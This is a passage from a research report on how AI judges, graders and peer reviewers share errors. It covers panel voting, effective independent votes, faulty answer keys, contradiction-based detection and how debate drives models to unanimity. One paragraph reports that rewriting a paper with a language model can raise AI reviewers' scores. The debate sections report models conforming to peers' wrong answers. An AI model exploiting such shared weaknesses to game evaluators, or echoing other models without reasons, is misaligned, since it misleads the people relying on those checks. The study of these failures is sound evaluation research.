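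If these errors had been independent, all nine judges would have been wrong together on less than one item, but they were all wrong on 51. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of those, so they all gave the same wrong label on 29. Their error rate when unanimous was therefore 9.1%, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. On the other 22 items that all nine got wrong, they split between the two wrong labels, so a user would have seen them disagree. Unanimity was still informative, because the majority was right on 90.9% of unanimous items and only 63.1% of the rest.

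Kohli repeated the test on three more datasets and compared the panel with its best member. He also simulated nine judges that had the same patterns of error on items of similar difficulty but voted independently.

| Task | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Nine independent judges (simulated) | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implication between sentences (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
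| The same task, other texts (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| Choosing the better chatbot answer (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The best single judge matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other three tasks. But the best judge varied by task, with Qwen3-32B leading on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. A user without an answer key can't tell which judge is best, so they have to compare the panel with a judge picked at random. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, and the panel scored 4.5 percentage points higher. That gain is far smaller than the 26 or so points that voting would have added if the judges' errors had been independent.

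Kohli could do little to reduce the overlap. Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the answers left the panel at 2.15 to 2.17 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step (chain-of-thought) was worse, with 1.94 effective votes and an accuracy of 69.2%. Models from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than models from different ones. The models in each of the three most correlated pairs were from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, with a φ of 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each developer reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro from the nine judges raised the majority's accuracy by 1.3 points.

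More sophisticated ways of combining the votes also helped little. The Dawid–Skene method (1979) needs no answer key. It estimates the right answers from the votes, uses those answers to estimate each judge's reliability, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. When most judges share a mistake, the method treats the mistake as the right answer and lowers the estimated reliability of the judges who got the item right. On MNLI it scored 70.7%, worse than a simple majority vote. Weighting each judge by its true accuracy, which does need an answer key, gained 0.2 points. Across all four datasets, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one. A third method, which weighted judges to offset their correlations, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

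Some of these errors are doubtful because the human majority was taken as the truth. Where 45 people chose one label and 40 another, nine models that side with the 40 have arguably made no mistake. But on the 179 items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. The models may also err together because some items are hard for all of them. Difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, accounted for about 7% of the shortfall on MNLI. In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) instead inferred difficulty from the models' own results on other tests, and found almost no correlation left after allowing for it. The panel's models range from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to models from late 2025, so these results may be a poor guide to the strongest reviewers of late 2026.

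### When a panel beats its members

A panel with almost the same correlation can do much better. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) built one at Amazon to check product data. It had 21 judges, made by giving seven models from different developers three prompts each. Each judge decided whether the text of a product listing supported a claim such as "colour: silver", contradicted it or left it open. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Yet the majority agreed with the reference labels on 95.0% of 12,726 products, and none of the judges did better alone. All 21 agreed on 36% of the products. An expert checked 100 of these unanimous verdicts and 300 split ones, and overturned none of the unanimous verdicts and 12 of the split ones.

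Scarinci and colleagues set the reference labels in a way that favours the panel. Each product came with a label from the program that generated it. For 89% of products, the panel's majority matched that label and became the reference without further checks. An expert decided the other 11%. On most items, therefore, the majority was right by definition and any dissenting judge was wrong. The audit of unanimous verdicts doesn't have this problem, but it is small. If 3% of such verdicts were wrong, a sample of 100 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty.

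Even so, an error rate of 3% would be a third of the one Kohli found, at nearly the same correlation. The difference probably comes from the task, since a listing either mentions a silver finish or doesn't, while people disagree about what many sentences imply. Scarinci and colleagues also found that varying the models helped more than varying the prompts. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

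Voting did almost nothing for the small judges that Laddha and colleagues tested, which were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether a solution agreed with it. The top judges were right 92% to 97% of the time in mathematics, but only 76% to 80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. When the best judges all struggle with the same kind of question, a vote among them can correct few of their errors. Telling the judges to be strict or lenient, or to adopt one of four other personas, changed the top judges' accuracy by no more than 0.55%. Debates among three judges, lasting up to five rounds, lowered accuracy in every set-up tested.

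### Questions that every model gets wrong

Even a large and varied pool of models can all fail on the same problems. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 330 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. Voting cannot produce a correct answer to those problems, and neither can any other method that picks one of the models' answers. This limit does not apply to a debate that arrives at an answer none of the models gave at first, as some of Du and colleagues' debates did.

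All 67 models failed together on 17 problems, or 5.2%. Chen compared this rate with what the correlations between pairs of models would predict. He assumed that one common factor, such as difficulty, affects all the models, and set its strength to match the measured correlations. This predicted that all the models would fail together on 2.1% of problems, or 2.3% when he used a separate correlation for each of the 2,211 pairs. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, but even 3.0% is above both predictions. The models therefore all fail together more often than their pairwise correlations imply, though faulty answer keys could explain some of these failures.

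The measured overlap also depends on the question format. When Chen asked the GPQA science questions without their multiple-choice options, no model correctly answered 12.7% of them. With four options, a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, so in a large pool at least one model will nearly always guess correctly. Multiple-choice tests can therefore hide questions that no model can answer without guessing.

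In a smaller pool of 15 models, at least one was right on 97.0% of a set of hard multiple-choice questions, while the best single model got 85.0%. Recovering that 12-point difference is hard because it requires knowing which model to believe on each question. Chen tried four ways of predicting this on an easier set, where perfect prediction would have gained 4.4 points. The most successful method captured 9% of that gain, which was indistinguishable from zero. Another method asked GPT-5-mini to choose a model for each question, and it chose the best overall model every time.

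Models' errors can overlap heavily even when the answer is a number and there are many ways to be wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 by measures that give less weight to a few extreme items. The panels in this study averaged their estimates, and the average is too high if every model's estimate is too high. The advantage Liu found in mathematics, where wrong answers scatter and correct ones coincide, helps a panel that votes for an exact answer but not one that averages.

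### Agreement as a sign of confidence

Companies often use agreement between answers to decide which ones to accept automatically and which to send to a person. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined the simplest kind of agreement, in which one model answers the same question many times. Fifty-three students in a graduate course asked models of the GPT-4.1 family questions from GPQA and the AIME mathematics competition, repeating each question 50 times. A model's most common answer was more likely to be right when the model gave it more often, but the relationship was weak. Rank correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA, which has four options per question, and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers.

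Self-agreement was least informative for the largest model, GPT-4.1. It reached at least 80% agreement with itself on 77% of GPQA questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Its most common answer was wrong on 52% of all GPQA questions, so high agreement made an answer only slightly more likely to be right. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini repeated itself less and was about as accurate. When it reasoned step by step, 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, the lowest rate of any set-up on GPQA. Step-by-step reasoning therefore made one model's self-agreement more trustworthy in Ding's test, although it made different models err together more often in Kohli's. In a smaller check with Claude models, Ding found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than chance would explain, at least among the two smaller sizes.

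GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025, but newer models show the same pattern. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of one model tried to work out what a teammate in the card game Hanabi believed. A single copy was wrong 32% of the time for GPT-5.4-mini and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. All three were wrong together 16% of the time for GPT-5.4-mini and 9% for Opus 5.5. If their errors had been independent, those rates would have been 3.4% and 0.15%. Three copies were thus worth 1.64 independent observers for GPT-5.4-mini and only 1.11 for Opus 5.5, the more accurate model.

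Models with quite different designs can share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three language models from autumn 2026 with Jev, a "decision model" that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers and writes no text. The models marked essays, chatbot replies and other texts against set criteria. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

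Some of this overlap may reflect a difference in standards. On criteria with a graded scale, Jev and the language models generally gave lower marks than the human raters did, and agreed with each other more than with the humans. Human raters may follow conventions that aren't written into the criteria, and any judge that reads only the criteria will then differ from the human raters in the same direction. For someone who wants to know how people would mark an essay, though, a second AI judge still confirms the first one's mistake.

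### AI reviews of scientific papers

Scientific papers are a harder case because a reviewer has to find the problems as well as judge them, and no answer key lists everything wrong with a paper. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei et al., 2026) used the recorded judgements of human reviewers instead. Up to eight models from different developers reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. The process followed the stages of a real conference: separate reviews, the authors' reply, discussion, and a decision by the area chair, a senior reviewer.

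Each model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as human reviewers' scores agreed with each other. But together, the eight models scored papers only about as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. When Wei and colleagues pooled every criticism from all eight reviews, 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised were still missing.

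In its summary of the study, Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that letting the models read each other's reviews brought their ratings closer together but no closer to the human ratings. In another experiment, nine AI models acted as area chair. All nine opposed the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of papers when they worked from AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they worked from the human reviews. For one paper that the conference had rejected, all nine recommended acceptance after reading AI reviews, while most recommended rejection after reading the human ones. Because the same models made both sets of decisions, the extra unanimous disagreements with the conference came from the reviews they read.

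Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out the missed weaknesses, and adding instructions not to conform. None of them both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

These figures measure distance from human reviewers, who also make mistakes. A weakness that only a person raised may not be real, and the models get no credit in the main count for problems that only they noticed. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with well-paid experts' reviews that editors and authors had judged unusually good, and found the AI reviews better by every measure they could construct. Both results can be true, since an editor may get a better review from a model than from an expert but still learn less by adding a second model than by adding a second expert.

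AI reviewers also don't always reach the same verdict. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four models review 200 articles that leading journals had already published. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them. Such disagreement is poor evidence of independence, since two reviewers can notice the same things in a paper and differ only in how severely they judge it. Planted errors are a better test because their locations are known. When Hamroun added one serious flaw to each article, the models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

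Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and found equally large differences. Given the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. When reviewers differ this much, a majority vote would discard many errors that only the best one found, so an editor would do better to collect every objection and check each one. Their own system, Skepthical, merges reports from several models and checks claims with algebra software, code and the cited papers. It found 70.6% of the astrophysics errors, more than any single model, though on machine-learning papers GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions did about as well.

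The clearest weakness the systems shared was in finding citation errors. In the astrophysics papers, Skepthical found 46.7% of the planted citation errors, such as a sentence that reversed what a cited paper had concluded. It was the only system that always retrieved and read the cited papers, and no other system found more than 26.7%. Reviewers who see only the manuscript will all tend to miss such errors, and adding more of these reviewers helps less than giving one of them the cited paper.

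Authors can also exploit weaknesses that models share. The position paper *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. It found that AI reviewers agreed with each other too much, both about the same paper and across different papers, and that rewriting a paper with a language model could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. If the same rewrite raises scores from several models, a panel of them gives little protection against it.

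Human reviews are also becoming a less independent standard as reviewers turn to the same models for help. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) compared the criticisms in different reviews of the same conference paper and found that the reviews had become less independent in both content and wording. The study could not show that AI use caused the change, partly because some AI use leaves no trace in the text. But a conference that asks three people for separate reviews may already be getting criticisms from the same model in more than one of them.

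## Why models make the same mistakes

Software engineers ran into correlated errors long before AI reviewers existed. Some safety-critical systems use N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system uses the majority's output. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. The program reads radar data, checks 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted.

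Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more tests. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs had failed independently at the same rates. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and students at both universities made the same ones. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the overlap partly to ambiguous specifications, but Knight and Leveson had corrected their specification after an earlier experiment and thought that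 none of the shared faults came from ambiguity in it.

Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years after the experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated it with AI programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and got a similar result. They used five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently.

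Most of the faulty programs failed on two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them if they are nearly in line. Even when two faulty programs came from different agents, they often failed on exactly the same inputs, as 87 of 158 such pairs did.

Voting still helped. A majority of three programs failed on 131 tests on average, compared with 387 for a single program. But one very bad program accounts for more than half of the single-program failures, and without it the average for a single program drops to 173.

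### How uneven difficulty produces joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs can fail together when no programmer influences another. Consider everyone who might write the program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose program would fail on input x. Two programmers chosen at random work independently, so the probability that both their programs fail on that input is θ(x)². Across all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is the average of θ². The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

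P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, so two programs fail together at least that often. Their failures are independent only if θ is the same for practically every input.

Suppose half the inputs each cause 1% of programs to fail and the other half each cause 19% to fail. The average failure rate is 10%, so two programs would fail together 1% of the time if their failures were independent. The actual rate is (0.01² + 0.19²) / 2, or 1.81%, and the extra 0.81% is the variance of θ, the fraction of programs that fail on a given input. Three programs fail together 0.34% of the time, compared with 0.1% under independence.

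In this example φ is only 0.09. The φ of about 0.4 found in panels of AI judges requires much more uneven difficulty. For example, models could have the same 10% failure rate by never failing on 78% of items and failing 46% of the time on the other 22%, which gives a φ of about 0.4. Liu's model of shared difficulty applies the same idea, using a Beta distribution for θ.

Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended the theory to programs developed by different methods, and showed that this makes joint failure less likely. If one method fails on 1% of the first half of the inputs and 19% of the second half, and another method has the opposite pattern, programs from the two methods fail together only 0.19% of the time, about a fifth of the 1% expected if their failures were independent. A panel therefore gains most from reviewers that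 find different things hard.

θ is simply the share of programs that fail on an input. It is high if the input is inherently difficult, but also if most programmers learned the same wrong formula. Eckhardt and Lee's equation holds in both cases, so it can't identify the cause.

### Evidence for each cause

The simplest explanation is that some parts of a task are inherently difficult. Knight and Leveson asked their students which parts of the problem had caused the most trouble, and the answers were surprisingly similar. Both the students and the AI agents made mistakes with geometry, which suggests that the task itself is partly responsible. But the agents' models learned from text and code that people wrote, so they may have picked up human mistakes too.

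Overlapping training data is another possible cause. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* argues that models with a shared "training heritage" have the same blind spots even when they come from different providers. If so, models from one developer, which probably share the most data, should make especially similar mistakes. The measured effect is modest. Kim and colleagues found that having the same developer raised the match rate between wrong answers by only 2 to 7 percentage points. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found an average error correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them. When Zinner grouped models by the questions they failed, the groups matched the developers barely better than chance, scoring 0.012 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

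These results could mean that training data matters little, or that it does matter but developers use so much of the same text that changing developer barely changes the data. Testing this would require training otherwise identical models on different texts.

Different models seem to have been trained on some of the same exam questions. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 12 models only the answer options from medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. The two best models reconstructed about a quarter of them, though they may have inferred some from distinctive options. On average, models were 7.4 percentage points more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct, so training on the same questions seems to produce shared right answers more than shared wrong ones.

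Training on another model's outputs could copy its mistakes, because the new model learns the wrong answers along with the right ones. This cause has the weakest direct evidence. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 almost always chose the same option when both were wrong. Heavy copying would produce this pattern, but so would using two versions of one underlying model. A proper test would train two copies of a model, only one of them on another model's answers, and compare their mistakes.

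Models may also share a habit of overlooking changes to familiar material. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) examined 5,552 wrong answers from 18 models. In 8% of them, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, instead of reading the detail that had been changed. Altered riddles isolate this habit well, because a model that gives the textbook answer has probably relied on the familiar wording. Two reviewers with the same habit would both approve a contract in which one word of a standard clause had changed. The main cause of error in that test, however, was misperceiving images, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

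The remaining possible cause is a faulty document or prompt that every model receives. Zinner (2026), in *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, tested this directly and found that a shared error made models fail together more often without noticeably raising their average failure rate. Eight model services were given tasks with a planted error to find and repair. In one condition, all eight received the same version of the error. In the other, each received a version drawn at random from the same pool. The average failure rate was 59.9% with the shared version and 59.2% with separate draws. (The rates are high because a response counted as a failure unless it contained the exact repair in the required form.) All eight services failed together on 117 of the 1,677 tasks with the shared version, compared with 77 with separate draws.

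This evidence is only suggestive. Zinner did not weight the tasks as planned and omitted a preliminary check that the study would have failed, so the study did not meet his criteria for confirmation. The share of tasks on which at least half the services failed also fell slightly, from 69.7% to 69.0%. In his earlier study, a harsher test that gave models conflicting instructions made joint failures 4.3 times as common, but he does not claim that such conflicts are common in practice.

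### The dispute over difficulty

Researchers disagree about how much of the overlap is due to difficulty, largely because they measure difficulty differently. Kohli measured it by how much people disagreed, and found that it accounted for about 7% of his panel's shortfall. In an August 2026 working paper from Future Shock, a small publisher, Zinner estimated difficulty from the models' own answers and found that it explained almost all of the overlap.

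He used a standard method from educational testing, the two-parameter logistic model:

P(model i answers question j correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(sᵢ − bⱼ)))

Here sᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty, and aⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. After fitting these values, Zinner checked whether two models still failed together more often than the formula predicts.

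Across 27,842 questions, the median agreement between models was 0.498 on Goel and colleagues' CAPA measure. After adjusting for fitted difficulty, the median correlation between the models' remaining errors was −0.018. These are different measures, so the drop doesn't give the percentage of agreement that difficulty explains, but the second figure means that the typical pair had no overlap beyond what the fitted difficulty predicts. Only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions to compare. In a separate panel, ten models answered 1,500 new questions, and a small positive dependence of 0.068 remained between models from different families.

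This method can count a shared misconception as difficulty. Suppose people find a question trivial, but nine in ten models get it wrong because they have learned the same myth. The question looks very hard based on the models' answers. The formula then predicts that an average model will fail 90% of the time and that two will fail together 81% of the time. The observed failure rates match these predictions, so no correlation remains, even though the myth caused every failure.

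The fitting procedure also pushes the remaining correlation towards zero. A standard fit sets each question's difficulty so that the predicted and actual numbers of failures match. If some models fail a question more often than predicted, others must fail it less often, and these differences roughly cancel out across all pairs. A near-zero average correlation is therefore weak evidence that the models share no misconceptions. The method is better at finding groups of models that fail together more often than the rest.

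Human disagreement has the opposite weakness, because it misses tasks that people find easy but models find hard for a good reason, such as reading a badly scanned table. Inherent difficulty could therefore explain much more of the overlap than Kohli's 7%, and much less than Zinner's result suggests.

Models may make the same mistake because an item is hard for everyone or because they share a misconception. The cause makes no difference to a user with a unanimous verdict, who doesn't know which items are hard, but it matters more for choosing a remedy. The panel needs more capable reviewers if an item is hard for everyone, whereas a person, a calculator or the original document may catch a misconception that only the models share.

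### When the models are right and the answer key is wrong

Models sometimes appear to share a mistake because the answer key is wrong. Every model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong.

EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a preprint of 1 December 2026 by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They compared the answers of 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the answer key. The key was wrong on 63 of them, and the other six remain unresolved. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already found 34 of the wrong keys, and Yue and Vance found the other 29.

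The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63 questions. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and on the second the experts chose a different answer from the models. In one typical case, the question was what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right because GDP counts only domestic production.

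Scoring these models against the original key would have produced 69 unanimous errors, of which at most eight were real. But MMLU-Redux had corrected the key for 85 questions in this set, and all 12 models disagreed with the original key on only 34 of them, so a search based on unanimity would have missed 60% of the faulty keys.

Even a few wrong answer keys can greatly inflate the measured correlation. Two models that are each right 95% of the time and make independent errors have a true φ of zero. If 2% of the keys are wrong and neither model ever matches a wrong key, the measured φ is 0.28. If the models are right 99% of the time, it rises to 0.66, because wrong keys then account for most of their apparent errors. This may explain part of the finding that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Chen writes on *CO · FAILURE*, a web page about his study of 67 models, that blind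 spots common to every model are rare once the grading is correct.

When models agree on an answer that differs from the key, their agreement is weaker evidence of a faulty key if the panel is small and its models tend to make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) used three models to look for faulty keys in MMStar, a test with images. On 134 of the 1,500 questions, every model that gave a usable answer chose the same option, which differed from the key. The study treats these questions only as candidates for review, because when two of its models were both wrong according to the key, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% by chance.

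The same problem appears in medical exams, though it is less certain whether the models or the answer key are right. All 12 models disagreed with the key on 107 of the 3,076 questions that Nananukul and Kejriwal used, and on 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same answer. Some questions had garbled options, and others depended on whether a qualified research finding counts as "yes" or "maybe". One asked whether the Barthel index, a score of how well patients manage daily activities, is an adequate measure of stroke outcome on its own. The correct answer according to the key was yes, but all 12 models answered no.

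Nananukul and Kejriwal asked a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, to audit the keys. It judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions (61%), compared with 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed with each other (13%). Faulty keys would produce this difference, but so would a misconception that Opus 5.5 shares with the other models, because it would then reject the key on the questions they all got wrong. Using a model to audit the key is therefore circular. Yue and Vance's figures are stronger because people checked the disputed keys. No clinician has checked the keys for the medical questions, and Nananukul and Kejriwal describe these questions as needing review, not as confirmed errors.

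### Detecting shared errors without an answer key

Gorbett and colleagues looked for shared errors without an answer key by checking for contradictions. They gave two models a claim and, separately, its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is false.

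In their example, two models judge 100 such pairs of claims and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of these, they also accept the true claim, so the contradiction exposes the error. In the other four, they reject the true claim. Gorbett and colleagues proved that no analysis of the verdicts alone can identify these consistent errors without further assumptions, because confident, correct models would give the same verdicts if the accepted claim were true and the rejected one false.

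In tests of 15 openly available models on several sets of claims, contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset, after correction for the models' tendency to answer "yes". On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models typically accepted together were false, and contradictions could prove only 2 to 11 percentage points of these false. Checking for contradictions works worst for models that rarely contradict themselves, because nearly all of their shared errors are consistent.

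Gorbett and colleagues also tested probes, simple classifiers trained to judge from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Two probes both accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for the models' own yes-or-no answers. The probes did better because they were more accurate. Their errors were no more independent, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.25 for the answers.

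Finally, they trained a detector to rank the claims that both probes accepted by how likely each was to be false. When trained on labelled examples from the same dataset, the detector ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On datasets it had not been trained on, the figure fell to about 65%, and in 67 of 428 tests the detector did worse than guessing. Reading both models gave no advantage over reading the better one alone. A probe trained to tell true claims from false ones did better, at 90%, but it also needed labelled examples from the same dataset.

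## How debate turns disagreement into unanimity

Suppose two of the three models checking the child's prescription approve the dose and the third objects. A vote would end there, two to one, and the pharmacist could see the objection. In a debate, each model sees the other two answers alongside its own, usually with the reasoning behind them, and all three answer again at the same time. A model may keep its answer, switch to another model's, or give a new one. The procedure doesn't check whether a model has a good reason to switch. After two or three rounds, or once the models agree, a majority vote on the final answers usually decides.

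In a debate, a model may change its answer for three reasons. It may reconsider, making a change it would also have made if asked to look again on its own. It may conform because the other models gave a different answer. Or it may be persuaded by their reasons. Conformity adds little to a vote, which already follows the majority, and reconsideration doesn't need a debate. The case for debate therefore depends on persuasion, and on models being persuaded of right answers more often than wrong ones.

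### How much of the gain comes from voting

When a debate beats a single model, the improvement may come from the discussion or from having several answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated these two effects. Five copies of one model answered questions from seven tests, and the study compared the majority answer before debate with the majority answer after several rounds. The table shows average accuracy when every copy could read all the others' answers.

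| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote of five, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

For Qwen, voting's lead over two rounds of debate comes almost entirely from arithmetic, where voting was right 99% of the time and debate 76%. On the other six tests combined, the two were level, though debate was slightly ahead on four. For Llama, voting won on five of the seven tests. Du and colleagues had found debate well ahead of voting in arithmetic, so the result depends heavily on the model and the set-up. But Choi and colleagues found no general advantage for debate that would justify the extra rounds.

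They also proposed a mathematical explanation. In their model of debate, each participant assigns a weight to every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, each participant adds 1 to an answer's weight for every participant that gave that answer, including itself.

Suppose three participants each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one. Each is right with probability 60%, so on average 1.8 of the three answers are right. After one round, the expected weight on the right answer is 3 + 1.8 = 4.8 out of a total of 5 + 3 = 8, so the expected probability of a right answer is still 60%. If all three answer correctly, the probability rises to 75%, and if all three answer wrongly, it falls to 37.5%. Over all possible outcomes, the rises and falls cancel out on average, which makes the process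 a martingale.

The theorem assumes that the participants a model reads have, on average, the same belief in the right answer as the model does, which holds for identical copies that all read each other. More importantly, it assumes that participants only count answers. If right answers came with better arguments and the participants could recognise those arguments, the expected belief in the right answer would rise. The theorem therefore shows only that exchanging answers doesn't help on average unless something favours the right ones. In the experiments, the average accuracy of the five copies stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts.

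The process is closely related to the Pólya urn, in which you repeatedly draw a ball at random and put it back with another of the same colour. The expected share of each colour never changes, but if one colour gains a larger share by chance early on, it tends to keep it. In a debate, the first few answers can likewise settle the outcome.

### A group that only copies

A simpler model shows how a group can become unanimous without learning anything. Three reviewers each start with one of two verdicts. In each round, each reviewer copies the previous verdict of a randomly chosen member of the group, possibly itself, until all three agree.

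If k of the three reviewers are right at the start, each reviewer copies a right answer with probability k/3. The expected number of right answers in the next round is 3 × k/3 = k, and it stays k in every later round. At the end, either all three are right or none is, so the expected number is also 3 times the probability of a unanimous right verdict. That probability is therefore k/3, the share of reviewers who were right at the start.

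| Right at the start | Vote is right | Copying ends right |
|---|---|---|
| Three of three | 100% | 100% |
| Two of three | 100% | 67% |
| One of three | 0% | 33% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

When two of the three are right, voting always succeeds and copying succeeds two times in three. When only one is right, voting always fails and copying succeeds one time in three. In both cases, copying quickly eliminates dissent. A group split two to one has a 1 in 3 chance of becoming unanimous in the next round, with an 8 in 27 chance of settling on the majority's answer and a 1 in 27 chance of settling on the minority's. After three rounds, 30% of split groups are still split, and after twelve, less than 1% are.

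Copying lowers accuracy when reviewers are usually right. Three independent reviewers who are each right 80% of the time reach 89.6% by majority vote, but copying brings the group back to 80%, the accuracy of a single reviewer. Unanimity also becomes less informative, because copying makes every verdict unanimous and raises the share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong from 1.5% to 20%. If each reviewer is right only 40% of the time, copying is more accurate than voting (40% versus 35%) because it sometimes lets the minority view win.

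### How quickly dissent disappears

Debates among real models become unanimous about as fast as the copying model does, even though real models can reason about each other's answers. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) ran debates among three copies of the same small open model, and repeated this with Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The 2,400 questions covered knowledge and reasoning, moral judgements, and requests that a model should sometimes refuse. In a control condition called reflection, each copy answered the same number of times but saw only its own earlier response.

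On a subset of 600 questions, the exchange lasted twelve rounds. By the end, 94% to 99% of the groups that started out divided were unanimous, compared with about 36% under reflection. Unanimity therefore came mainly from reading the other copies rather than from having more time to think.

The agreement brought little improvement in accuracy. After three rounds of debate, the majority answer was correct about 1.2 percentage points more often than the majority of the first answers for Qwen and Gemma, and 0.5 points more often for Llama, which could be chance. These figures exclude questions with numerical answers and those on which a copy gave no readable answer. After debate, all three copies gave the same wrong answer more often than after reflection, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama.

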